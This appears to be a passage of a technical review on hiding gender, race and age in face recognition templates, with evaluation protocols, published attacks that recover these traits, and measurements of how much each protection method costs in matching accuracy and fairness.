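Despite the objection, encryption need not reduce matching accuracy. The proof that perfect matching rules out perfect hiding assumes that the attacker and the matcher see the same template and can make equal use of it. Measured in bits, an encrypted template hides nothing, since someone with unlimited time could try every key until one produced a sensible template. In practice that would take far too long, so the key holder gets full matching accuracy and everyone else gets nothing. The trade-off returns only if the operator also wants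 protection after the key is lost. For this case, Melzi and colleagues propose removing what attribute information they can from the template, then distorting it with a personal key, then encrypting it. The matching accuracy lost in the removal step can't be recovered.

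## How is protection tested, and why do many methods fail the test?

Researchers test protection by training classifiers to predict an attribute from protected photographs or templates. A method passes if the classifiers do no better than guessing. Many methods passed their designers' tests but failed later ones, usually because the original classifiers were too simple or badly trained, or because nobody had tried a different kind of attack. A few methods hid gender only by making all templates nearly identical, which left them useless for recognising anyone.

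### The 2020 protocol

*Privacy Evaluation Protocols for the Evaluation of Soft-Biometric Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Terhörst, Huber and colleagues, 2020) identifies four faults in earlier tests. Most studies assumed an attacker who knew little about the protection. The studies tested mainly gender, and often reported plain accuracy, which a large group can dominate. Each study also used its own procedure, so nobody could compare the results.

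Their own protocol assumes an attacker who has the protected data, knows the method, and owns a labelled collection of faces and enough computing power to use it. The strict version works as follows:

1. Split a face collection into at least three parts, with no person in more than one part.
2. Train the protection method on one part and tune it on another.
3. Protect the remaining faces and split them again, into faces for training the attackers, tuning them and testing them.
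4. Train each attacker twice, on the original and on the protected templates, and compare its balanced accuracy on the same test faces.

A looser version, for small collections, trains the attackers on the faces from step 2, which the method has already learned to protect.

It matters that a gender classifier is tested on people who were not in its training data, because it may otherwise recognise the person rather than their gender. Öztürk and colleagues measured this effect on one version of TEMPER. A neural network was right about the gender of 88.7% of the faces of people it had trained on, but its balanced accuracy on other people was only 51.7%.

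For templates, Terhörst and colleagues recommended four attackers, none of them a neural network: random forests, support vector machines, logistic regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most similar known templates. But when Öztürk and colleagues ran several attackers on 196 versions of earlier methods, a neural network was the strongest on 127.

### One number for privacy and matching

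The protocol also recommends measuring matching at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 or lower, following the EU border agency Frontex. To sum up the privacy side, it uses the suppression rate

γ = (A − A′) / A,

where A and A′ are the attacker's accuracy before and after protection. This figure is hard to compare across attributes. If gender accuracy falls from 96% to 50%, the suppression rate is 48% and protection is complete. The same 48% for race, starting from 90%, leaves an attacker at 47%, almost twice the chance level for four groups.

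Kaushik and colleagues still reported the suppression rate in 2025, along with a "privacy gain", which their printed formula defines as the drop in "recognition performance". If that means how well the system recognises people, a system that recognises nobody would get the highest score.

To weigh privacy against matching, the protocol uses the privacy gain identity loss coefficient:

PIC = (AE′ − AE) / AE − (RE′ − RE) / RE.

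AE and AE′ are the attacker's error rates before and after protection, and RE and RE′ are the matcher's. Truncating ArcFace templates to 42 numbers raises the best attacker's error on gender from 4.0% to 29.3%, a relative increase of 6.3. It also raises the share of genuine pairs that the matcher rejects from 2.4% to 8.0%, a relative increase of 2.3. The coefficient is the difference between the two, 4.0. TEMPER at the same length has almost the same matching accuracy and a coefficient of 8.1.

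Because the coefficient is based on relative changes, it is sensitive to the starting errors. If the attacker's error starts at 4%, complete protection of gender adds 11.5 to the coefficient. The coefficient then stays positive until the matcher rejects 30% of genuine pairs, a rate few operators would accept. If a weaker attacker starts at 18%, complete protection adds only 1.8. The protocol also recommends plotting the matcher's error against the error of the most successful attacker, which avoids this problem by showing both errors directly.

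### An attack that only compares

A template can defeat ordinary classifiers and still reveal gender through its similarity to other templates. Osorio-Roig and colleagues exploited the high scores that a protected matcher still gives to lookalikes, who mostly share a gender. Their attack has four steps:

1. Collect photographs of women and men in equal numbers, one per person.
2. Run them through the same protection software as the stolen template.
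3. Compare the stolen template with each of them, using the protected system's own comparison rule.
4. Average the scores of the ten most similar women and of the ten most similar men, and guess the gender with the higher average.

If the ten closest women have an average similarity of 0.41 and the ten closest men 0.35, the attacker guesses "woman". The attacker does not train a model and needs only a working copy of the software. A majority vote among the 11 closest faces did almost as well.

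The researchers tested this attack on PFRNet, which separates identity from gender inside the template, and PE-MIU, which shuffles blocks of the template. The attacker's photographs always came from a different collection than the targets. On PFRNet, they reported that ordinary classifiers averaged 65% and the attack about 80%. On PE-MIU, the averages were 52% and about 89%.

This comparison overstates the advantage of the attack, because it sets an average over four classifiers against the best form of the attack. The individual results in the same paper also give higher classifier averages than the two in its text:

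| Method | Average of the four classifiers | Best classifier in each test | Matching attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFRNet | 70.6% | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| PE-MIU | 57.2% | 62.8% | 88.7% |

An attacker who picked the right classifier would have learned nearly as much about gender from PFRNet as the matching attack did. When the attacker's photographs came from CelebA, the best classifier was right 86.0% of the time and the matching attack at most 72.9%. Osorio-Roig and colleagues attribute the matching attack's weak result to PFRNet's training on CelebA, which should hide gender especially well in those faces. This explanation is not fully convincing, because the classifier could still learn gender from the same faces.

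For PE-MIU, the attack was 26 points better than the best classifier, because the comparison rule makes up for the shuffling. Öztürk and colleagues later built an attack specifically for PE-MIU that uses a statistical model of unprotected templates to work out the original order of the blocks. For blocks of 32 values or more, it brought leakage to within 11% of the level without protection.

A system that returns only "match" or "no match" is harder to attack, but someone who can make many attempts may still succeed. At a threshold with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the most similar stranger in the attacker's collection would have matched in 0.01% to 61% of attacks, depending on the collections. When there is a match, that stranger's gender is a good guess at the target's.

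### Classifiers that train with the method

Some methods train a template against an attribute classifier until the classifier does no better than chance. That classifier's low accuracy is poor evidence of privacy, because the method has adapted to it specifically.

Elazar and Goldberg showed this for text in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). After 50 rounds of training, their classifier predicted a protected trait with 49.0% accuracy, about the same as a coin toss. A new classifier of the same design, trained afterwards on the same data, reached 56.0%.

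The gap was larger for one TEMPER variant. At every privacy weight tested, the classifier used in training scored at most 51.8% on gender, while a later attacker scored at least 62.2%.

Öztürk and colleagues explain how this can happen. During training, the classifier received templates with random noise added, but the operator stores them without noise, scaled to length 1. If a template value varies as much as the noise on it, the noisy value can carry at most ½ log₂(1 + 1) = 0.5 bits. If the transform makes the value ten times smaller and the noise stays the same, the variance falls 100-fold, and the limit falls to ½ log₂(1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.007 bits. The training classifier can then detect almost nothing, but scaling the stored template to length 1 undoes the shrinking, so the trait is as easy to detect as before.

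The software set a minimum noise level, so the noise could not shrink along with the values. At one of the higher privacy weights, 92% of the noise levels were at this minimum.

### Why a failed attacker proves little

A classifier trained afterwards can also fail for reasons unrelated to privacy. In the same TEMPER variant, training had shifted all templates a long way in one direction, so after scaling they differed only slightly from each other. A neural network trained on the raw values classified every face in the IJB-C collection as male, giving a balanced accuracy of 50.0%. Öztürk and colleagues then rescaled each template value to a standard spread and gave women and men equal weight in training. A neural network trained this way reached 70.4% on the same templates.

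Unequal group sizes caused a similar failure for race. White people appear in 77% of the training images with race labels. Without equal weighting, a network trained on templates shortened by IVE, which deletes the most revealing values, put 96.1% of the RFW test faces in the Caucasian group. Its balanced accuracy was 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A properly trained network reached 40.4%.

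A successful attacker is much better evidence than a failed one. For an attribute with two values, an attacker with balanced accuracy b proves that the template holds at least

1 + b log₂ b + (1 − b) log₂(1 − b)

bits about it, if both groups are equally common. At 62.2%, that is about 0.04 bits, and the template may hold far more that this attacker missed. At 50%, the formula gives 0.

Öztürk and colleagues report the strongest of four types of attacker (a neural network, logistic regression, a support vector machine and a nearest-neighbour classifier), because a thief with labelled faces can run the same comparison and use the best one. No type was strongest in every case. The support vector machine was strongest on 46 of the 196 versions of earlier methods, mostly on shortened templates. Logistic regression, the simplest of the four, was strongest on 14 of 41 versions of TEMPER with a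 high privacy weight.

Taking the highest of several scores also inflates the result somewhat by chance. Even on templates that held almost no information about the face, the best attacker scored 50.5% on gender. To measure this effect, the researchers shuffled the labels among people 1,000 times and rescored the same predictions each time. In 97.5% of the shuffles, the best score on gender stayed below a limit that ranged from 50.0% to 51.4%, depending on the templates. They therefore count gender leakage as near chance up to 52.5%. By the stricter shuffling test, only four versions of TEMPER were indistinguishable from guessing, two for gender and two for race.

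### When all templates become alike

A method can also lower leakage by making all templates nearly the same, as the privacy funnel did at its strongest setting. Öztürk and colleagues call this representation collapse. They detect it by comparing the similarity scores of same-person pairs with those of strangers, since both are close to 1 in a collapsed system.

PFRNet collapsed at its highest privacy weight. Gender leakage was at chance at that setting, so a study that reported only leakage would have ranked PFRNet among the best methods.

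Collapse can also be partial. In the version of the privacy funnel that accepted only 8.2% of genuine pairs, same-person pairs scored 0.055 higher than pairs of different people, compared with 0.741 higher without protection. Leakage figures therefore mean little without the same version's true match rate at a strict threshold.

Similar scores alone don't prove collapse. At its strongest settings, PASS also pushed all scores towards 1, but scores for same-person pairs stayed separate from scores for different-person pairs, and gender was still readable.

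### Attackers with similar data

An attacker learns more from labelled faces that resemble the stolen ones. Öztürk and colleagues normally trained their attackers on VGGFace2 and tested them on other collections. In an extra test, they split each test collection into halves with no people in common, trained attackers on one half and tested them on the other.

For one version of TEMPER, race leakage rose from 36.2% to 53.4%. At that level, TEMPER leaked more than PE-MIU, Multi-IVE and FaRM, three earlier methods it had beaten in the main comparison. The new attackers had only about 19,000 training images, so similarity to the test images made up for a training set more than 150 times smaller. Part of the rise may be because the test collection, RFW, has equal numbers of faces from its four groups, whereas only 6% of the VGGFace2 images show Asian people.

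Every version of TEMPER tested this way for race leaked more than the near-chance limit of 27.5%, though the best two came close, at 28.7% and 30.0%. Gender was better protected. Leakage stayed near chance for a version with 22 numbers and rose from 51.7% to 53.6% for one with 42.

This kind of attack is realistic when a thief can label part of the stolen database. The thief would be able to infer many people's gender from first names in the records, and might find some people's race in a staff survey stored in the same files. They could then train a model on those people and use it to predict gender or race for the rest.

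### Attacks on protected photographs

Early tests of methods for protecting photographs were also too weak. When Rot and colleagues published PrivacyProber, they noted that nobody had yet studied how much attribute information an attacker could restore.

Restoring a photograph can also show that someone altered it. Rot, Peer and Štruc (2022), in *Detecting Soft-Biometric Privacy Enhancement*, compared attribute predictions before and after restoration. If a classifier's gender prediction changes after restoration, the photograph was probably protected. An attacker then has reason to doubt the first prediction, which would otherwise seem reliable because most photographs are unprotected.

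*FaceLinkGen* tested systems that let a server recognise people without receiving a viewable photograph. Two of them, MinusFace and PartialFace, remove the coarse visual information that people rely on and scramble the rest. DecoyFace mixes in another person's face, so anyone who tries to rebuild the photograph gets a picture of the wrong person.

The attack copies a face recognition network and retrains the copy on protected data. The attacker runs the protection software on public photographs and trains the copy to compute from each protected version the template that the original network computes from the unprotected photograph. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two templates. The researchers used photographs of 30,000 people for this, and tested on others. A generator then turned the recovered templates into new pictures of the person, and two commercial face matchers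 checked them against the original photographs. Small networks added to the retrained copies also predicted gender, race and age directly from the protected data:

| System | Faces accepted by Face++ | Faces accepted by Amazon | Gender accuracy | Race accuracy, seven groups | Average age error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinusFace | 98.0% | 99.4% | 92.5% | 65.0% | 5.3 years |
| PartialFace | 99.4% | 99.6% | 93.5% | 68.6% | 4.9 years |
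| DecoyFace | 81.0% | 74.9% | 89.4% | 62.2% | 5.7 years |
| Unprotected photographs | – | – | 94.3% | 71.3% | 4.4 years |

The three systems barely hid the attributes. The acceptance rates are a less certain measure of identity because the matchers compared each new picture with the photograph it came from. Against a different photograph of the same person, Amazon's matcher accepted 78.4% of the pictures for MinusFace, 89.0% for PartialFace and 41.9% for DecoyFace, compared with 92.6% for pictures generated from unprotected templates. The researchers had to rebuild DecoyFace from its description because its code was not public.

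MinusFace and PartialFace seemed safe because their designers tested them against a badly trained attacker, a network that tries to restore the original photograph pixel by pixel. When the researchers trained this network with the original MinusFace recipe, Face++ accepted none of the restored MinusFace pictures and 0.8% of the PartialFace ones. After they added a step that normalises the network's internal values and switched to another training algorithm, Face++ accepted 99.8% of the MinusFace pictures and 100% of the PartialFace ones.

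The improved network still failed against DecoyFace, with only 1.4% accepted, because it restored the decoy's face. The researchers needed a different attack, not just better training. Both attacks require the attacker to run the protection software on their own photographs, so a secret key in the conversion would block them.

### Testing several attributes together

When a method protects gender, race and age at once, a convincing test has to use the same version of the protected template for all three. Each attribute needs its own set of attackers and its own figure, because an average can hide one attribute that is still easy to read. The published results for MultiPASS, SensitiveNets and ASPECD give separate figures, but these can still miss a leak.

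Let G be gender, E race and R the template. The information that the template holds about the two traits together is

I(G,E;R) = I(G;R) + I(E;R|G).

The last term is what the template reveals about race to someone who already knows the gender. Testing gender and race separately measures only I(G;R) and I(E;R), so neither test covers it. For the template that only separates Asian women and African men from Asian men and African women, I(G;R) and I(E;R) are both 0, and the last term is 1 bit.

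An attacker trained to predict the combination would find this leak. It would be right 50% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing, when choosing among Asian women, Asian men, African women and African men. With all 24 combinations of gender, race group and age band, blind guessing would be right 4.2% of the time.

Some attackers already know one of the traits, for example from a surname or an account record. To simulate them, researchers can give the gender classifier each person's true race and age group as extra inputs and report its accuracy within each group. Reporting accuracy by group also reveals uneven protection. If a classifier identifies gender correctly 50% of the time in three race groups and 80% in the fourth, its average accuracy is only 57.5%, although people in the fourth group have little protection.

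Chance is also the wrong baseline if the traits are linked in the population, as in the firm where most older staff are men. The test should then measure how much the template improves the guess an attacker could make from the linked trait alone.

These tests need about 385 people in each group to measure a rate near 50% to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. Covering all 24 combinations would take about 9,200 people, more than the 8,631 in the VGGFace2 training images. Many collections also contain few people from some groups, so researchers may have to merge age bands or accept wider margins of error for the smallest groups.

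## How much matching accuracy does protection cost?

In a 2026 comparison, the best method for hiding gender accepted 82.4% of genuine pairs, against 97.6% without protection. The best method for hiding race accepted 79.6%. Both figures are for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, with the attribute hidden almost completely. A version with slightly weaker protection, which let the attacker guess gender correctly 54.5% of the time, accepted 92.1% of genuine pairs. No published test seems to measure, at a strict threshold, how much matching accuracy is lost when an attacker's guesses of gender, race and age from the same template are all held near chance.

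### Why older figures look better

Early papers on hiding attributes usually reported small losses in matching accuracy. *Anonymizing k-Facial Attributes via Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), for example, reports a "minimal effect" on face verification after changing the pixels of cropped LFW photographs. Such a result can be correct for the test used and still mislead operators, because they need stricter thresholds. The original papers on Multi-IVE, PFRNet, PE-MIU and SensitiveNets all summarized matching by the equal error rate or by accuracy on LFW. *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems* (2025) sets its thresholds at false match rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and also reports the equal error rate.

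The equal error rate can rank two methods in the opposite order from their accuracy at a low false match rate. Öztürk and colleagues measured an equal error rate, where lower is better, of 12.0% for PE-MIU with shuffled blocks of four values and 7.7% for templates cut to their 12 leading principal components. But at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the matcher accepted 64.7% of genuine pairs with the shuffled templates and 60.8% with the short ones.

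This happens because a strict threshold depends on the few pairs of strangers with the highest similarity scores, and strangers' scores vary more when templates are short. If templates of 12 numbers pointed in random directions, one pair of strangers in 1,000 would have a cosine similarity above about 0.77. Two photographs of the same person averaged 0.756, so a threshold that strict rejects a large share of genuine pairs. With 42 numbers, the threshold falls to about 0.46, which most genuine pairs exceed. Terhörst and colleagues found the same problem with noisy templates, which matched about as well as negative templates by equal error rate but clearly worse at low false match rates.

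Accuracy on LFW understates losses in another way. The test has 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of strangers, and the score is the share of all pairs that the matcher gets right. A false match rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean wrongly matching just three pairs of strangers. The TEMPER version that accepted 82.4% of genuine pairs in the main test still scored 97.2% on LFW, down from 99.8%.

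Loose thresholds also make methods look more alike than they are. At a false match rate of 1 in 10, the matcher accepted 93.6% of genuine pairs with templates cut to 12 numbers and 97.2% with a version of TEMPER that hides race, a gap of 3.6 points. At 1 in 1,000, it accepted 60.9% and 88.4%, a gap of 27.5 points.

### Eleven methods at equal leakage

A method that leaks less usually matches worse, so a fair comparison has to hold either leakage or matching accuracy fixed. Öztürk and colleagues ran TEMPER, ten earlier methods and two controls that use no attribute labels, each at several strengths. For each limit on leakage, they picked the version of each method that accepted the most genuine pairs.

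All the methods used templates from the same ArcFace network and were trained on the same 8,631 people in VGGFace2. The matching test on IJB-C had 19,557 same-person comparisons and 15.6 million comparisons of strangers, so even a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 means more than 1,500 false matches. Each version hid only one attribute. Leakage is again the best score among four types of attacker.

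The table gives the true match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The first column for each attribute uses the leakage limit that the researchers call near chance, and a dash means that no version of the method met the limit.

| Method | Gender leakage ≤ 52.5% | ≤ 55% | ≤ 60% | Race leakage ≤ 27.5% | ≤ 30% | ≤ 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEMPER | 82.4% | 92.1% | 94.2% | 79.6% | 89.1% | 95.0% |
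| FaRM | 76.7% | 80.0% | 80.0% | – | 72.9% | 79.9% |
| PE-MIU | 64.7% | 87.9% | 87.9% | – | 64.7% | 94.6% |
| Multi-IVE | 15.7% | 50.4% | 68.8% | 20.8% | 57.7% | 80.8% |
| Privacy funnel (public code) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 32.7% | 8.1% | 30.9% | 54.4% |
| IVE | – | 54.8% | 79.3% | – | 54.2% | 78.5% |
| PCA truncation (control) | 5.1% | 60.8% | 82.3% | 37.3% | 60.9% | 82.2% |
| Random deletion (control) | 4.0% | 31.6% | 69.1% | 31.5% | 45.0% | 79.0% |

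LEACE, INLP, SensitiveNets and PASS are missing from the table because no version of them reduced gender leakage to 70%, let alone near chance. PFRNet reached chance only by making all templates alike, which left it accepting almost no genuine pairs. IVE came closest among the methods that failed, reducing gender leakage to 54.2% at best. With race leakage near chance, no earlier method accepted more than 20.8% of genuine pairs, while plain truncation, which uses no labels, accepted 37.3%.

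Protection reduces matching accuracy more at the stricter threshold. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 and with gender leakage near chance, TEMPER accepted 71.0% of genuine pairs, FaRM 64.2% and PE-MIU 56.8%, compared with 96.3% without protection. When gender leakage of up to 70% was allowed at the same threshold, PE-MIU accepted 93.6%, slightly more than TEMPER's 92.9%.

PE-MIU's results probably overstate its protection. Öztürk and colleagues built several attackers for shuffled templates, but they do not list the matching attack of Osorio-Roig and colleagues, which infers a face's gender from the templates most similar to its own and worked far better on PE-MIU than ordinary classifiers did.

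TEMPER's lead over the other methods is more secure, although the selection procedure favours it. The researchers chose the best versions of each method by their results on the test data, and TEMPER had 35 versions for gender while PE-MIU had five. To check the ranking, they redrew the people in the test at random 1,000 times. TEMPER led by at least 4.2 points for gender leakage up to 60% and race leakage up to 30%. At looser limits it led by only 0.4 to 0.6 points, which the extra versions might explain. On a larger face recognition network, TEMPER accepted 83.6% of genuine pairs with a gender leakage of 51.6%, so the result doesn't depend on a single network.

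The race figures hold only against attackers trained on VGGFace2, not against those with data closer to the test photographs. The comparison also leaves out methods that alter photographs. PrivacyNet, one such method, lost little matching accuracy, but it was not tested against retrained classifiers, so nobody can say how much private information it leaks or compare its loss of accuracy with that of the other methods.

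### How FaRM keeps faces apart

FaRM, the strongest earlier method for gender, trains without identity labels as well as without an attribute classifier. It measures how far a set of templates spreads out, using an estimate of the number of bits needed to store each template with a fixed error:

R = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / (nε²)) ZZᵀ).

Here Z is a table with one column for each of the n templates, d is the number of values in a template, ε is the allowed error and I is the identity matrix. The determinant, det, grows when the templates vary in many directions instead of a few. FaRM trains a four-layer network to raise R both for all the templates together and within each group.

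Suppose each template has two values and ε is 1. Half of the women have the template (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0), while half of the men have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). The women's templates vary in only one direction, so their R is ½ log₂ (3 × 1) ≈ 0.79 bits. For everyone together, the templates vary equally in both directions, so R is ½ log₂ (2 × 2) = 1 bit. Training raises the women's R towards 1 bit, which it reaches only when their templates vary as much in the second direction as in the first. If the men's templates also come to vary equally in both directions, a classifier has less information for telling the groups apart.

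The term in the objective that spreads out all the templates also discourages the network from making them identical. This is probably why FaRM keeps so much identifying information without any identity labels. FaRM doesn't guarantee that gender is gone, because R depends only on the variances and covariances of the template values, and two groups with the same overall spread can still be arranged differently.

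In the 2026 tests, longer training hid gender better but made matching less accurate. After three tenths of one pass through the training data, a neural network still identified gender 61.0% of the time, and the matcher accepted 84.6% of genuine pairs. After five passes, these rates were 52.2% and 76.7%, and after 30 they were 51.0% and 66.8%. TEMPER accepted 82.2% of genuine pairs at its lowest gender identification rate, 51.1%, so the further 0.1-point reduction after 30 passes isn't worth the loss in matching accuracy.

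### A thousand people at the door

If 1,000 staff members use a face recognition door with a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, the unprotected system wrongly refuses 24 of them. With TEMPER protecting the faces and gender prediction near chance, it refuses 176. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, TEMPER raises refusals from 37 to 290.

Most of the privacy can be gained with a much smaller loss of matching accuracy than that. The next table compares the refusals with how well a thief could guess the gender of 1,000 strangers, half of them women, from their stolen templates. All the protected versions have the same privacy weight, λ = 3, and differ only in length.

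| Template | Genuine users refused, out of 1,000 | Thief's correct guesses, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected, 512 numbers | 24 | 960 |
| TEMPER, 96 numbers | 48 | 605 |
| TEMPER, 62 numbers | 58 | 570 |
| TEMPER, 42 numbers | 79 | 545 |
| TEMPER, 22 numbers | 176 | 522 |

Going from no protection to 96 numbers removes 355 correct guesses and adds 24 refusals. Going from 42 numbers to 22 removes only 23 more correct guesses but adds 97 refusals. Blind guessing would be right 500 times, so an operator has to decide whether those last 23 guesses matter. They might matter for a register of refugees but would hardly matter for a gym.

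An operator could also accept more false matches in order to refuse fewer people. With 62 numbers, TEMPER refused 5.9% of genuine pairs at a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000, 3.6% at 1 in 100 and 1.8% at 1 in 10. The unprotected matcher refused 2.3% at 1 in 1,000. To refuse no more people than before, the operator would therefore have to accept more than ten times as many false matches. (These figures come from a separate analysis with slightly different thresholds, so they differ by a tenth of a point from those in the tables.)

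The door example is also optimistic for systems that compare one photograph with another. IJB-C often has several photographs or video frames of a person, and the matcher combines them into one template, which reduces the effect of bad shots. On RFW, which compares single photographs, the true match rate at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 was 96.8% without protection, 61.2% for the version with 42 numbers and 27.8% for the version with 22.

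These two figures are rough because only 12 pairs of strangers set the RFW threshold. The test is also harder because every pair of strangers comes from the same race group. But the loss persists at looser thresholds, where the measurement is more reliable. A version with 42 numbers and a higher privacy weight accepted 83.1% of genuine RFW pairs at a false match rate of 1 in 10, compared with 99.7% without protection. For a system that stores one passport photograph per person, the RFW figures are probably the better guide.

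### Who gets refused

Hiding an attribute changes which people the matcher confuses. Öztürk and colleagues used the Gini index to measure how evenly errors fall across groups. The index is 0 when all groups have the same error rate, and for two groups it is the difference between their error rates divided by the sum. The study compared versions with gender leakage of up to 60%, so the TEMPER version here is the one with 62 numbers and 57.0% leakage rather than the one with leakage near chance.

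| Template | False matches per 1,000 pairs of women | Per 1,000 pairs of men | Gini index of false matches | Women refused | Men refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| TEMPER, 62 numbers | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| PCA truncation, 22 numbers | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 21.2% | 16.3% |

The threshold in each row gives about one false match per 1,000 pairs of strangers overall. Without protection, the rates for two women and for two men are both higher than that, so the rate for a woman and a man must be lower. With TEMPER, all three rates are about the same. False matches become fairer for women because the matcher can no longer use gender to help rule out half of all strangers.

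The gap in refusal rates between women and men grew from 1.5 to 3.3 percentage points, although the ratio of women's rate to men's fell slightly, from 1.9 to 1.7. Women benefit most from the drop in false matches, but they also bear more of the extra refusals. Whether this is fairer depends on which mistake does more harm. A false match can send the police to the wrong person, while a refusal at a door delays someone by a few minutes but does much more harm if the door leads to food aid.

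The gap in false match rates narrowed more for race. Without protection, two Asian people were falsely matched about five times as often as two white people. With a TEMPER version that leaked 36.2% for race, they were falsely matched 1.6 times as often, and the Gini index over four groups fell from 0.30 to 0.12.

Results for single photographs were mixed. On RFW, at a false match rate of 1 in 100, hiding race made false matches more even across races, cutting the index from 0.40 to 0.12. Hiding gender made them less even between women and men, raising the index from 0.05 to 0.10, though they had been nearly even before.

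A method that leaves the attribute readable may not help. Dhar and colleagues built PASS to make face recognition fairer. In the 2026 tests, its gender version, at a leakage of 91.0%, falsely matched pairs of women 2.5 times as often as pairs of men, up from 1.8 times without protection. This suggests that the benefit is fragile, but it doesn't refute the original results, because the tests used a reimplementation with different training data and a different network.

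### Hiding several attributes together

The methods that hide several traits at once leave it unclear how much doing so reduces matching accuracy. MultiPASS lost little accuracy but left gender and skin tone readable, and DebFace, which also handles age, has no leakage figure comparable to those above.

Methods that use no attribute labels give the best available evidence on joint protection at a strict threshold, because they treat all traits alike. Öztürk and colleagues tested such templates for both gender and race:

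| Method | True match rate | Gender leakage | Race leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| PE-MIU, blocks of 16 | 94.6% | 62.8% | 38.7% |
| PE-MIU, blocks of 8 | 87.9% | 54.9% | 30.6% |
| PE-MIU, blocks of 4 | 64.7% | 52.1% | 28.6% |
| PCA truncation, 42 numbers | 92.0% | 70.7% | 48.5% |
| PCA truncation, 22 numbers | 82.3% | 58.4% | 35.1% |
| PCA truncation, 12 numbers | 60.8% | 54.6% | 28.8% |
| PCA truncation, 8 numbers | 37.3% | 54.3% | 27.3% |
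| Added noise | 58.2% | 85.4% | 68.0% |

Noise clearly gives the least protection for the accuracy it loses. PE-MIU looks best, though the doubt about lookalike attacks remains. Truncation hides gender and race well only at lengths where the matcher rejects at least 40% of genuine users. None of the rows includes age or covers an attacker who tries to predict gender and race in combination.

Hiding gender with TEMPER lowered the true match rate by 15.2 points, and hiding race lowered it by 18.0. Both versions shorten the template to 22 numbers, which by itself lowers the rate to 82.3%. Training against a gender classifier added nothing to that loss, and training against a race classifier added 2.6 points. A version that hid both would shorten the template only once, so it might accept about 80% of genuine pairs if the two kinds of training didn't interfere. Adding the two losses together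 would count the effect of shortening twice and give a rate of 64.4%.

The changes that hide gender and race could well interfere with each other, and the combined loss of accuracy could then exceed the sum of the separate losses. Suppose the threshold is 0.60 and two photographs of Anna have a similarity of 0.70. If hiding gender lowers it by 0.08 and hiding race lowers it by another 0.08, either change alone leaves the similarity at 0.62, above the threshold. Both together lower it to 0.54, and the matcher rejects the pair. Separate tests would have recorded no loss for Anna. A template of 22 numbers also has little room for hiding a second trait, and an operator might have to shorten it further to keep predictions of both traits near chance. The order in which a method hides the traits can also matter a great deal, as it did for ASPECD.

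Hiding age could reduce matching accuracy less than hiding gender or race, because an ideal matcher would ignore age anyway, but the 2026 comparison didn't include age.
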